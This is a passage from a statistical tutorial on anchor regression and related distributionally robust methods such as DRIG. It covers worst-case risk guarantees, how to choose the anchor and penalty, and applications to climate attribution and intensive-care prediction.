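The anchor explains the first term of this sum and nothing else, so the objective is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

Setting its derivative to zero gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The coefficient is 2 when the analyst adjusts for the anchor (γ = 0), 1.67 for OLS (γ = 1), and 1.29 for γ = 5. It approaches the causal value of 1 as γ grows.

Now suppose the analyst applies the rule in a new region where the wind shifts exposure by t, so that X = t + H + U. The expected squared error there is

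(3 − b)² + (1 − b)²(1 + t²) + 1.

| Rule | b | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t² = 5 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for the anchor (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| OLS (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| 2SLS (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

2SLS recovers the causal coefficient, and its error is the same for every shift in exposure. When nothing shifts, it has the largest error of the four rules because it ignores the information exposure gives about housing. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has lower error than OLS once |t| exceeds about 1.48, and 2SLS has lower error than both once |t| exceeds about 3.46. In general, 2SLS has lower error than anchor regression with a given γ when t² exceeds 2γ + 2.

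The error in the new region is the objective with t² in place of γ, so an analyst who knew t in advance would choose γ = t². The error also grows with t², so the objective for a given γ equals the largest error over all shifts with t² ≤ γ. OLS has γ = 1, so it minimizes the largest error over shifts no larger than those in the training data, where t was 1 in one region and −1 in the other.

### The objective equals worst-case risk

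Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues extends this equality to any number of predictors, anchors and hidden variables. In their model, every variable in X, Y and H is a linear function of the others, plus its own noise and a direct contribution from the anchors. Let ε be the vector of noise terms and MA the vector of anchor contributions, where the matrix M records how strongly each anchor directly affects each variable.

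The derivation takes three steps.

1. Because the model is linear, we can solve its equations and write the residual of any rule b as a weighted sum, Y − X·b = w·ε + w·MA. The weights w depend on b and on the model's coefficients.
2. In a new environment, a shift v takes the place of MA and nothing else changes. The noise has mean zero and does not depend on v, so the expected squared error is E[(w·ε)²] + (w·v)². In the training data, regressing the residual on A removes w·MA and leaves w·ε. The first term of this error is therefore the first term of the objective.
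3. It remains to find the largest value of (w·v)². The theorem allows every shift v for which (u·v)² ≤ γ·E[(u·MA)²] for all weight vectors u. Taking u = w shows that (w·v)² is at most γ·E[(w·MA)²], and some allowed shift reaches this bound. Since w·MA is the part of the residual that the anchor explains, the bound is the second term of the objective.

Together, these steps show that, for every b,

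anchor objective = largest value of E[(Y − X·b)²] over all allowed shifts.

The minimizer of the objective therefore has the smallest worst-case risk of any linear rule. The equality holds for every b, so an analyst can also use it to compute the worst-case risk of a rule already in use at a hospital. If the shift is random, the limit applies to its mean square.

The condition in the third step limits the direction of the shift as well as its size. If the anchor never moved the residual along some direction in the training data, the right side of the inequality is zero for every γ, and the theorem allows no shift in that direction. Consider the original hospital model with an anchor that affects exposure:

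X₁ = A + U

Y = X₁ + V

X₂ = Y + W

A shift of one unit in exposure raises exposure, inflammation and the marker by one unit each, so it doesn't change the error of any rule whose two coefficients add up to 1. The most accurate of these rules has coefficients (0.5, 0.5), and anchor regression returns it for every γ. Its error is 0.5 however far exposure shifts. But if the assay for the marker reads 4 units too high, as in hospital D, the error is 4.5, and raising γ doesn't reduce it because the anchor never changed the assay's calibration.

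Suppose the training data also include two batches of the assay, one reading a unit too high and the other a unit too low, and the analyst adds the batch as a second anchor. The coefficients become (1 + γ)/(2 + γ) on exposure and 1/(2 + γ) on the marker. With γ = 4, the marker's coefficient is 1/6, and the error is at most 0.83 if the assay drifts by no more than 2 units. The causal rule has an error of 1 and is better only when the drift exceeds about 3.2 units. If the assay never drifts, this protection raises the error from 0.5 to 0.72.

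### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses the following assumptions:

- Every equation is linear, in the training data and in the new environment.
- Nothing in the system causes the anchor, and the anchor is independent of all the noise terms.
- The coefficients and the noise distribution are the same in the new environment. Only the shift is new, and it does not depend on the noise.
- The shift satisfies the limits on direction and size.

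The third assumption is the hardest to defend, and the training data cannot confirm it. A new hospital may differ in how strongly exposure affects the lungs, or in how much patients vary, and the theorem does not cover such changes in general. The method also uses only differences in means. If two hospitals differ only in how much exposure varies, the hospital label explains none of the residual, and every γ gives the same rule.

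The analyst does not need to know the causal graph, however. Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 possible graphs for one predictor, one hidden variable and one anchor, including some with feedback loops. The theorem applies to all of them as long as the equations have a unique solution. It allows hidden confounders and does not require an invariant set of predictors.

The theorem also does not require the anchor to be a valid instrument. According to *Distributional anchor regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2022), an anchor only has to be a source node in the graph, meaning that no arrows point into it. It may directly influence the predictors, the target and the hidden confounders. Valid instruments are rare. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) gives smoking and socioeconomic status as medical examples. Both affect a patient's current health and later outcomes, and their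 distributions differ between places and periods. Neither could be an instrument for the effect of current health, but either could be an anchor if nothing else in the model caused it.

### When the anchor acts on the confounder

In a second example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift occurs in the hidden confounder, and the causal effect of X on Y is again 1. A rule that uses this true effect predicts worse than OLS, than adjusting for the anchor, and than anchor regression with γ = 5, for every size of shift.

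A small change to the wind example reproduces this pattern. Let A now label a poorer and a richer region, which differ in housing instead of wind:

H = A + N

X = H + U

Y = X + 2H + V,

where N, U and V have variance 1. If housing shifts by t in a new region, the error of a rule b is

(3 − b)²(1 + t²) + (1 − b)² + 1,

and anchor regression gives b = (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ).

| Rule | b | Error at t = 0 | Error at t² = 5 |
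|---|---|---|---|
| True causal effect | 1 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| Adjusting for the anchor (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| OLS (γ = 1) | 2.33 | 3.22 | 5.44 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 2.71 | 4.02 | 4.43 |
| 2SLS (γ → ∞) | 3 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal rule does badly because a region with worse housing has more inflammation than its exposure alone would produce. A coefficient of 3 accounts for this, since a one-unit shift in housing raises exposure by one unit and inflammation by three. The earlier worst-case guarantee for causal coefficients does not apply here because it required H to stay unchanged.

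The coefficient of 3 predicts well in this setting but is a bad basis for policy. If the government cut everyone's exposure by one unit, inflammation would fall by one unit, not three. The 2SLS rule also predicts poorly when exposure shifts for reasons other than housing. A shift of 2 units in exposure alone raises its error from 5 to 21, while the causal rule's error stays at 5.

The training data cannot warn the analyst about this. Consider a different model, in which A is a valid instrument and the causal effect really is 3:

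X = A + G + U

Y = 3X − 2G + V,

where G is a hidden confounder. If A takes the same two values and all the noise terms, including G, are Gaussian with variance 1, this model and the housing model produce exactly the same joint distribution of A, X and Y. Anchor regression therefore returns the same rule with the same worst-case risk. The guarantee is correct in both cases, but it protects against a shift in housing in one and against a shift in exposure in the other. What the analyst can see in either case is that exposure and inflammation moved between regions in a ratio of 1 to 3, and the theorem covers new regions that differ in the same ratio.

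### When the anchor acts on the target

Anchor regression can handle interventions on Y, which leave ICP without an invariant set, if Y affects some of the predictors. Suppose that the severity of a seasonal virus, A = ±1, raises or lowers inflammation directly:

X₁ = U

Y = X₁ + A + V

X₂ = Y + W

Anchor regression gives exposure a coefficient of 1/(2 + γ) and the marker a coefficient of (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). As γ grows, the rule gives more weight to the marker, which is an effect of inflammation, and less to exposure, the only measured cause. This is sensible because the marker reflects the virus and exposure does not. With γ = 9, the error is at most 0.91 for shifts of up to 3 units in the severity of the virus, while the causal rule has an error of 10 when the shift is 3. If Y affected none of the predictors, they would contain no information about the virus, and no choice of γ could help.

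Sometimes no linear rule can resist all the shifts in the training data. Suppose the regions in the exposure example differ in both wind and housing, with a separate, independent anchor of variance 1 for each. A rule is immune to wind shifts only if b = 1 and to housing shifts only if b = 3. Anchor regression then returns b = 2 for every γ, with a worst-case risk of 3 + 2γ. No linear rule has a lower worst-case risk, so the theorem holds, but this risk increases without limit as the shifts grow.

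An immune rule exists when Rothenhäusler and colleagues' projectability condition holds, which requires that some b make the residual uncorrelated with the anchor. The analyst can test this condition on the training data. It holds whenever there are at least as many predictors as anchors and the anchors move the predictors in sufficiently different ways.

### Reading the coefficients

When the anchor is not a valid instrument, anchor regression lacks ICP's main guarantee, a bound on the probability of calling a non-cause a cause. Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that the causal coefficients are then no longer identifiable and that only the guarantee about prediction remains. Bühlmann describes what such methods provide under weaker assumptions as a "diluted form of causality". That phrase overstates the result in the housing example, where the causal effect is 1 and raising γ from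 0 to infinity moves the estimate from 2 to 3. A larger γ brings the estimate closer to the causal effect if the anchor is a valid instrument, but in general it only makes the prediction rule less sensitive to the anchor.

Different studies can still agree, which is a weaker property. Suppose a second study of the wind example covers regions that lie further apart, so that A has variance 4. OLS then gives 1.33 instead of 1.67, although the equations are the same. The limit for large γ is 1 in both studies. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the limits agree for any two populations with the same coefficients and directions of shift, even if the shifts differ in size, provided that the projectability condition holds and the noise differs at most by a common scale factor. In the housing example, two studies would likewise agree on 3, so agreement between studies is not evidence that the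 coefficient is causal.

There is one situation in which the coefficients do have a causal meaning without anyone having to assume that the instrument is valid. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call a rule anchor stable if it is the same for every γ, and they show that it is enough to compare γ = 0 with the limit for large γ. Their Theorem 4 states that the coefficients of an anchor-stable rule are causal effects, with no hidden confounding between X and Y, if four conditions hold:

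- The causal graph has no feedback loops.
- The projectability condition holds.
- Some anchor acts directly on each predictor.
- The distribution is faithful, so no effects cancel out exactly.

Hidden confounding biases the estimate that adjusts for the anchor, while a direct path from the anchor to Y biases the estimate that uses the anchor as an instrument. If the two estimates agree, the simplest explanation is that neither problem is present, and the theorem's fourth condition rules out the possibility that the two biases happen to be equal.

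Two examples from this section show why the other conditions are needed. In the hospital model with a single anchor on exposure, the rule (0.5, 0.5) is anchor stable even though the marker does not cause inflammation. The third condition fails because no anchor acts directly on the marker. In the example with separate anchors for wind and housing, b = 2 is anchor stable although the causal effect is 1. In this case, the projectability condition fails.

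In a real sample, the two estimates never agree exactly, so the analyst has to judge whether they differ by more than chance would explain. If the anchor barely moves the predictors, the 2SLS estimate is so imprecise that failing to detect a difference is very weak evidence of a causal effect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues expect anchor stability to be most useful for screening large numbers of candidate effects.

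## Choosing the anchor and the penalty on real data

Anchor regression protects against shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to a size set by γ. This guarantee holds for any valid anchor and any γ, so the analyst has to choose both. A bad choice can make the guarantee irrelevant to the new data or make predictions less accurate for no benefit.

### What to use as the anchor

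The anchor should encode the differences the analyst expects between the training data and the data the rule will be used on. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend using location as the anchor for a rule that has to work in new places, and the experimental batch for one that has to work on new batches. Time is the natural anchor for a rule that will be used in later years. The anchor can label whole datasets or groups within one dataset.

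With a categorical anchor, the penalty acts on the mean residual in each category. A numerical anchor entered as a single column gives weaker protection, because the penalty acts only on a linear trend. If a rule predicts too high in the first and last years of a study and too low in the middle, a linear trend in year may explain none of the residual. Dividing the years into periods and using these as categories avoids this problem.

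The fitted rule uses only the predictors, so the anchor has to be known only for the training data. A hospital label can therefore serve as an anchor, even though it would be useless as a predictor at a new hospital, for which the training data provide no coefficient.

Each additional anchor can add directions of protection, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that anchors for shifts that will never occur make the rule needlessly conservative. In the earlier example with two assay batches, protecting against drift raised the error from 0.5 to 0.72 if the assay never drifted.

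The anchor must not be an effect of X or Y. Suppose an analyst predicts inflammation Y from exposure X₁ alone, where X₁ = U and Y = X₁ + V. The analyst uses as the anchor a severity score that doctors record at discharge, A = Y + W. All noise terms have variance 1. OLS gives the correct coefficient of 1, but its residual V is correlated with the score because the score depends on V. Anchor regression reduces this correlation by raising the coefficient to (1 + 2γ)/(2 + γ), which is 1.5 for γ = 4. If exposure then shifts by 3 units in a new region, anchor regression has a mean squared error of 3.5, compared with 1 for OLS.

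An anchor also has no effect if all its groups have the same means. Rothenhäusler and colleagues met this problem when studying gene activity in different human tissues, where tissue was an obvious choice of anchor. The data had already been normalized within each tissue, so average activity did not differ between tissues. Standardizing the predictors and the target separately within each hospital likewise removes the differences that anchor regression uses.

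### Unequal and small groups

By default, the penalty weights each group by its size. Suppose one hospital has 9,000 patients and two others have 500 each, and a rule has a mean residual of 0 in the large hospital, 1 in the second and −1 in the third. The average squared mean residual is 0.1 if every patient counts equally and 0.67 if every hospital does. Weighting by size barely penalizes this rule, even though it is wrong in two of the three hospitals. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore usually advise weighting the groups equally when their sizes differ.

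Equal weights make small groups more influential, and these have noisy means. Even if a rule's true mean residual is zero in a group of m patients, the observed mean differs from zero by chance, and its square averages σ²/m, where σ² is the residual variance. The penalty therefore also acts on ordinary noise. If all groups have m independent observations, the effective penalty weight is

γm / (m + γ − 1),

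which never exceeds m. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, points out this limit. With 24 observations per group, setting γ to 2 has the effect of 1.92, but setting it to 100 has the effect of only 19.5. With one observation per group, the effective weight is always 1, so anchor regression gives the OLS rule whatever the analyst chooses.

### Setting γ from a quantile

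An analyst who knows how large future shifts will be can set γ directly. If the shifts will be at most twice as large as those in the training data, γ should be 4, because the theorem limits the square of the shift. Few analysts know how large future shifts will be. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also interpret γ in a way that doesn't require a structural causal model.

Suppose that X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and consider the expected squared error of a rule at a given value of the anchor, such as one region. This error is the variance of the residual within the region plus the square of its regional mean. The variance is the same in every region because the variables are jointly Gaussian. The mean residual is normally distributed around zero across regions, so its square equals its average square times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. A given quantile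 of the regional error therefore equals the anchor regression objective with γ set to the same quantile of that chi-squared distribution. To minimize the 95% quantile of the error, the analyst sets γ to 3.84.

The table applies this to the earlier wind example, where X = A + H + U and Y = X + 2H + V, but replaces the two regions with a normally distributed anchor of variance 1.

| Quantile of regional error | γ | Coefficient b | Error at that quantile | Error of OLS at that quantile |
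|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.81 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| 68% | 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 1.43 | 4.15 | 4.42 |
| 95% | 3.84 | 1.34 | 4.32 | 4.93 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 1.23 | 4.54 | 6.17 |

OLS is the best choice for the 68% quantile. Choosing γ = 3.84 lowers the 95% quantile of the error across regions from 4.93 to 4.32 but raises the median from 3.42 to 3.92.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a similar result for a discrete anchor such as a hospital label. It assumes that hospitals have equal weight and differ only in their means, that these means are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that the new hospital's means come from the same distribution. With few hospitals, the data contain little information about this distribution. An estimate of a normal quantity's variance from six values has a standard error of more than half that variance, so the data don't justify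 a value as precise as 3.84.

### Cross-validation with whole groups held out

Despite these results, Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against taking γ from the chi-squared distribution, because the relation between γ and the quantiles is more complicated when the data are not Gaussian. They recommend cross-validation:

1. Choose a quantile of the error that matters, such as 90%.
2. Split the data into training and test parts so that each level of the anchor appears in only one part.
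3. Fit the rule on the training part for several values of γ. For each value, compute the average squared error in every test group and take the chosen quantile of these errors.
4. Repeat for other splits, average the results, and keep the γ with the lowest average.

The second step is essential because if patients from the same hospital appeared in both parts, the test patients would have the same shifts as the training patients. Cross-validation would then measure ordinary accuracy on the training hospitals, for which OLS is already the best linear rule in large samples. Holding out whole hospitals measures accuracy at hospitals outside the training data. This still assumes that future differences between hospitals resemble past ones. If a new hospital differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, the chosen γ will be too small.

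Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the approach on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, after removing the effects of weekdays and holidays. They used the date as the anchor, with one level per day, because rentals vary from day to day for reasons the weather does not explain. They divided the data into five consecutive blocks and, for each block, fitted a rule to the other four and tested it on that block. Each block covers almost five months, so the training data contain the test block's part of the year only once.

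For the 90% quantile of the daily error, the best γ was about 2, which reduced the error by about 10% compared with OLS. For the 5% quantile, the best γ was about 0.35. Larger values of γ helped on the worst days and slightly increased the error on the easiest ones, which agrees with the theory. The best values do not match the Gaussian formula, which gives 2.71 and 0.004. The 10% figure is probably a little optimistic, because Rothenhäusler and colleagues used the same blocks to find the best γ and to measure the improvement.

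### When the choice of γ does not matter

If the solutions for γ = 0 and γ → ∞ agree, the analyst does not have to choose γ, because the same rule minimizes both terms of the objective and therefore every weighted sum of them. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, under their linear model and the projectability condition, such an anchor-stable rule has the same error for shifts of any size in the anchor's directions. Running OLS on the shifted data would also give the same coefficients.

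A causal interpretation needs the further conditions given earlier, such as an anchor acting directly on each predictor. Comparing the solutions at γ = 0 and γ → ∞ is useful when the analyst cannot tell whether the anchor is a confounder or an instrument. The first adjusts for the anchor, which is appropriate if it is a confounder, and the second is 2SLS, which is appropriate if it is an instrument.

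Rothenhäusler and colleagues used a weaker form of anchor stability to look for associations between genes that hold in more than one tissue. They used data from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project, which measured the activity of 12,948 genes in tissue taken after death from 714 people, and analysed the 13 tissues with more than 300 samples. The anchors included sex, the genotyping platform, summaries of genetic ancestry, and estimates of hidden factors that affect many genes at once. The hidden factors are not strictly valid anchors, because they were estimated partly from the gene activity itself.

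For each of 200 randomly chosen target genes, all the other genes were ranked in two ways. The first ranking used Lasso coefficients after adjusting for the anchors. The second used the smallest absolute value that a gene's coefficient took as γ varied from 0 to 1, which favours genes whose coefficients stay away from zero. The second ranking replicated better across tissues, measured by how many of the top-ranked genes in one tissue, up to 20, were also top-ranked in another.

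Associations replicated better across tissues, but prediction across tissues still did not work. A Lasso fitted and tested on separate samples from the same tissue explained 37% of the variance on average (R² = 0.37). When it was tested on another tissue, the average R² was slightly negative, which is worse than predicting the mean for every sample. The replicated associations need not be causal either, because the same hidden confounder could operate in several tissues. Because γ never exceeded 1 in the main comparison, the study also provides little evidence about protection against shifts larger than those in the training data.

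### Separating carbon dioxide from the sun

Climate scientists use detection and attribution to decide whether the climate has changed and which influences are responsible. They recognize each influence, such as carbon dioxide, by its spatial pattern, called a "fingerprint". In *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022) predicted carbon dioxide's warming influence, called its forcing, from maps of annual temperature and used the map of regression coefficients as the fingerprint. A brighter sun also warms the planet, so with ordinary regression, solar warming can be mistaken for the effect of carbon dioxide.

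*A direct approach to detection and attribution of climate change* (2019) uses solar forcing as the anchor and explains that the penalty favours the part of the climate's response to one influence that is distinct from its responses to other influences. The target, carbon dioxide, causes changes in the predictors, which are temperatures, so temperature has no causal coefficient to recover. The robustness theorem still applies because it does not require the predictors to cause the target.

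In the training simulations, the sun's output varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in either direction. In the test simulations it varied by 25, while carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year until it had quadrupled. The table gives the root mean squared error of the predicted forcing, in watts per square metre.

| Rule | Normal sun | Strong solar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 1.32 |
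| Anchor regression (γ = 100) | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Measured by squared error, anchor regression was 78% better when the sun changed strongly and 62% worse when it did not. A smaller γ might have reduced accuracy less. The test shifts were about 4.2 times as large as the largest training shifts, which corresponds to a γ of about 17 if the training data consist mostly of the two extreme solar states.

The experiment comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions by design. Székely and colleagues created the training data by scaling down the average temperature pattern of the strong solar changes, so the test shifts had the same direction as the training shifts and differed only in size. They also report accurate predictions of greenhouse-gas and aerosol forcing across different climate models, where the training and test data match less exactly.

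### Intensive care across nine databases

Hospital data rarely fit the theorem so well. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China, using the database as the anchor. One of the four tasks was to predict the logarithm of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The other three concerned lactate levels, kidney injury and circulatory failure.

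The researchers held out each of six core databases in turn, training on the other five and testing on the one held out. They used the remaining three databases only for testing, because they expected them to differ most: a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, a Chinese hospital whose data covered only patients with suspected infections, and a Chinese children's hospital.

They fitted linear anchor regression and anchor boosting, a nonlinear version that replaces the linear rule with a sum of decision trees. The theorem does not cover anchor boosting. For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the squared error by about 1% in four databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. The linear rule improved by 1% to 3% in three databases, including the children's hospital, and by less in two others.

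To judge whether such small gains matter, Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a model trained only on local data would need to match each external model. For several databases, the best γ roughly doubled this number. By that measure the improvement is substantial, but achieving it requires the best γ for each test database, which an analyst would not know in advance.

That value was hard to find. Cross-validation with one database held out at a time usually chose a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three most different ones. The researchers minimized the average error over the held-out databases, and the best γ for that average is close to 1 when the held-out databases have shifts of about the same size as the training databases. Minimizing the largest error instead would not have solved the problem. Some databases were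 much harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to the shifts, so the largest error did not identify the largest shift.

Setting γ from the expected size of the shift did not look promising either. Making the linear rule's ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger reduced the best γ by a factor of about ten. Londschien and colleagues know of no earlier work that explains this. Until someone explains it, an analyst who uses both penalties should choose them together.

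The objective also weights each database by its number of observations. Two American databases supply about 72% of the creatinine observations in the core, so they dominate the penalty whenever both are in the training data. The study does not report whether equal weights would have worked better.

Londschien and colleagues also tried other anchors for predicting lactate. One combined the database with the type of admission, insurance, ward and year. Another used the patient's identity, and a third used diagnosis codes, which are not valid anchors because hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay. With every choice, some γ above 1 improved the linear rule in the Salzburg database, the Chicago hospitals and the children's hospital. They conclude that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions. But if such different anchors all improve predictions at the same hospitals,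 the gains may not come from protection against the shifts that each anchor encodes. The severity-score example shows that an invalid anchor can also make predictions worse.

The best strategy changes once the target hospital has data of its own:

- **Very few local patients:** use the external model unchanged, including its γ.
- **More local patients:** refit the external model. For a linear rule, this means fitting the local data with a penalty for moving away from the external coefficients. For anchor boosting, it means keeping the structure of the trees and updating their predicted values. Cross-validation on local patients can now choose γ.
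- **Many local patients:** ignore the external data and train only on local patients, which makes anchor regression unnecessary.

For five of the six core databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once the hospital had data from about 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients. For the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients when predicting creatinine or lactate. Anchor regression reduced the error most at this hospital, but a small local sample was enough to match that performance.

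## Shifts that the anchor regression theorem does not cover

The intensive-care databases probably differed in ways that the anchor regression theorem excludes. A new hospital may differ in a variable that never shifted before or in how much its patients vary, or its patients may fall in a range where the relation is nonlinear. The theorem can cover a rare but large shift, but only if γ is so large that predictions get worse elsewhere. Some of these cases have methods with guarantees, but in others no method can protect against the shift without further assumptions.

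### Directions that never moved in training

Suppose we add a second pollutant, X₂, to the wind example:

X₁ = A + H + U

X₂ = G + W

Y = X₁ + X₂ + 2H + 2G + V

H and G are hidden confounders, all noise terms are independent with variance 1, and both causal coefficients are 1. The wind, A = ±1, moves only X₁. Anchor regression gives X₁ the same coefficient as before, (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), and gives X₂ a coefficient of 2 at every γ, because the part of the residual that involves X₂ does not contain A. If a new factory shifts X₂ by s, the expected squared error therefore rises by s² for every γ.

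The training data do not determine the causal coefficient of X₂, so a better estimator could not recover it. The slope of 2 could come from a causal effect of 2 with no confounding, from an effect of 1 with the confounding above, or from an effect of −2 with much stronger confounding. All three models can produce the same training data, but they predict different results when X₂ shifts.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what an analyst can still achieve in this situation. They assume a linear model in which shifts act on the predictors but not on Y or the hidden confounders. For each rule, they take the largest error over all allowed shifts and over all models that fit the training data. This error can be infinite unless the analyst limits the size of the causal coefficients. In the example, suppose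 the coefficient of X₂ lies between −c and c, and X₂ shifts by at most s. Their Theorem 3.1 then gives

worst-case risk = anchor objective + s²(c + |b₂|)².

In the worst model, the causal coefficient has size c and the opposite sign to b₂, so a shift moves the target and the prediction in opposite directions. Even a rule that ignores X₂ has extra error s²c². No method can prevent the error from growing with the shift, whereas for shifts in directions seen in training, the best achievable error levels off as the shifts grow.

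With c = 2, the extra term is 16s² for anchor regression and 4s² for a rule that does not use X₂. The best coefficient is (4 − 2s²)/(2 + s²) while s² is below 2, so it falls from 2 at s = 0 to 0.67 at s = 1. Once s² reaches 2, the best coefficient is 0, which Kostin and colleagues describe as abstaining from prediction in the new direction.

Dropping X₂ raises the error by 8 when nothing shifts. In the model above, where the true coefficient is 1, it also does not reduce the damage from a shift, because coefficients of 0 and 2 are equally far from 1. Dropping X₂ makes sense only if the analyst considers a negative effect a serious possibility. If the analyst knew that the effect lay between 0 and 2, the best coefficient for large shifts would be 1.

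Kostin and colleagues tested their method on single-cell gene data. They used each of 28 genes in turn as the target and the three genes most strongly correlated with it as predictors. They trained on ordinary cells plus cells in which one predictor gene was knocked out, then tested on mixtures of that knockout and knockouts of the other two predictors. Anchor regression did best when the test data contained only the knockout seen in training. When the test data also included the other knockouts, anchor regression did worse than OLS, and their method, which allows for shifts in new directions, did better than both. A plausible reason is that, with correlated predictors, a larger γ moves weight away from the predictor that shifted in training and onto predictors that did not. Raising γ as a general precaution can therefore make predictions worse.

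### Changes in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in means between environments. Londschien shows that the anchor regression theorem still holds when the noise level differs between training environments, as long as the noise in the new environment follows the average training distribution. An analyst who expects the new environment to be noisier than the training average needs a method that also uses differences in variance.

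Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose such a method, called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). Let R_e(b) be the expected squared error of rule b in environment e, and let environment 0 be a reference in which the noise and interventions are smallest. DRIG minimizes

R₀(b) + γ · Σ w_e(R_e(b) − R₀(b)),

where the weights w_e add up to 1. Setting γ = 0 gives OLS in the reference environment, and γ = 1 gives OLS on the pooled data. With two environments, the limit for large γ is the causal Dantzig.

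The guarantee follows from the linearity of the model. Let ε be the vector of noise terms in an environment, including any interventions. The residual of a rule is a weighted sum w·ε, so its squared error depends only on the matrix of second moments S_e = E[εεᵀ]. The DRIG objective is the error a rule would have if this matrix were

S₀ + γ · Σ w_e(S_e − S₀).

It is therefore also the largest error over all environments whose second-moment matrix is no larger than this one in any direction. These environments include interventions on Y and on hidden confounders, and changes that rescale the noise instead of adding to it, but the coefficients in the equations must stay the same.

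In the earlier wind-and-housing model, X₁ = I + H and Y = X₁ + H + V, and wind direction I has variance 1 in one region and 4 in the other. The regions have the same means, so anchor regression gives the pooled OLS coefficient of 1.29 at every γ. With equal weights, DRIG gives (6 + 3γ)/(4 + 3γ), which approaches the causal coefficient of 1 as γ grows.

| Rule | b | Error if Var(I) = 1 | Error if Var(I) = 8.5 | Error if Var(I) = 20 |
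|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS in the first region (DRIG, γ = 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.38 | 6.25 |
| Pooled OLS, or anchor regression at any γ | 1.29 | 1.59 | 2.20 | 3.14 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 1.11 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| Causal coefficient | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With γ = 5, DRIG minimizes the worst error over regions where the mean square of I is at most 8.5. A constant shift and a wider spread can produce the same mean square, so differences in variance during training also protect against later shifts in the mean. If the noise in every variable increases between two environments, DRIG protects against shifts in all directions, which anchor regression cannot do with only two environments.

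DRIG contains anchor regression as a special case. If environments differ only in their means and the reference is unshifted, then R_e(b) − R₀(b) is the square of the mean residual in environment e, and the two objectives are identical if the weights match the environments' frequencies.

DRIG's protection depends on having an unshifted reference. In the example with one upwind and one downwind region, A = −1 and A = 1, every rule without an intercept has the same error in both regions. This makes the second term of the DRIG objective zero, so DRIG returns OLS at every γ, whereas anchor regression reduces the coefficient as γ grows. DRIG would need a third region with A = 0 to match anchor regression. Shen and colleagues state that DRIG protects against a larger class of shifts than anchor regression, but that comparison also requires an unshifted reference.

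### Nonlinear relations

The anchor objective extends easily to a nonlinear rule f by replacing the residual Y − X·b with Y − f(X) and penalizing the part that the anchor explains. Anchor boosting works this way, and the same loss can train a neural network. But Londschien notes that the robustness of such models needs a separate analysis. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about DRIG, whose objective also accepts nonlinear rules.

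For a nonlinear rule, the anchor objective may not equal the worst-case risk. For example, let X = A + U and Y = X + V, where A = ±1 marks the two training regions and U and V are Gaussian noise with variance 1, and let the rule be f(X) = X + 0.5(X² − 2). X² averages 2 in both regions, so the mean residual is zero in both, and the anchor objective equals 2.5 at every γ. In a new region where A = 3, the rule's mean squared error is 26.5. For a linear rule, γ = 9 would have covered that shift. The proof for linear rules relies on the residual changing in proportion to the shift, which fails when f is curved.

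Distributional anchor regression, by Kook and colleagues, extends the method to predict a whole distribution for Y, so it can handle ordered categories and censored outcomes, such as survival times known only to exceed the length of a study. It replaces squared error with the negative log-likelihood, and the ordinary residual with a score residual, which measures how the log-likelihood would change if the model's intercept shifted slightly. In logistic regression, this is the outcome minus the predicted probability, so the penalty is large if the model predicts too many cases in some hospitals and too few in others. Kook and colleagues support the method with simulations and an application, but have no counterpart of the worst-case theorem. The proof for squared error does not carry over because a predicted probability does not change linearly with the predictors.

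Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) prove a more basic limit on nonlinear prediction in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. If the relation can be any continuous function and new environments can move the predictors outside their training range, no method can guarantee nearly optimal worst-case error, even with unlimited data. Suppose every patient in training has an exposure between 0 and 10. Two continuous functions can agree on this range, yet one can give an inflammation of 100 at exposure 12 and the other −100. Any prediction at 12 is wrong by at least 100 for one of these functions, and the same argument holds for any larger number.

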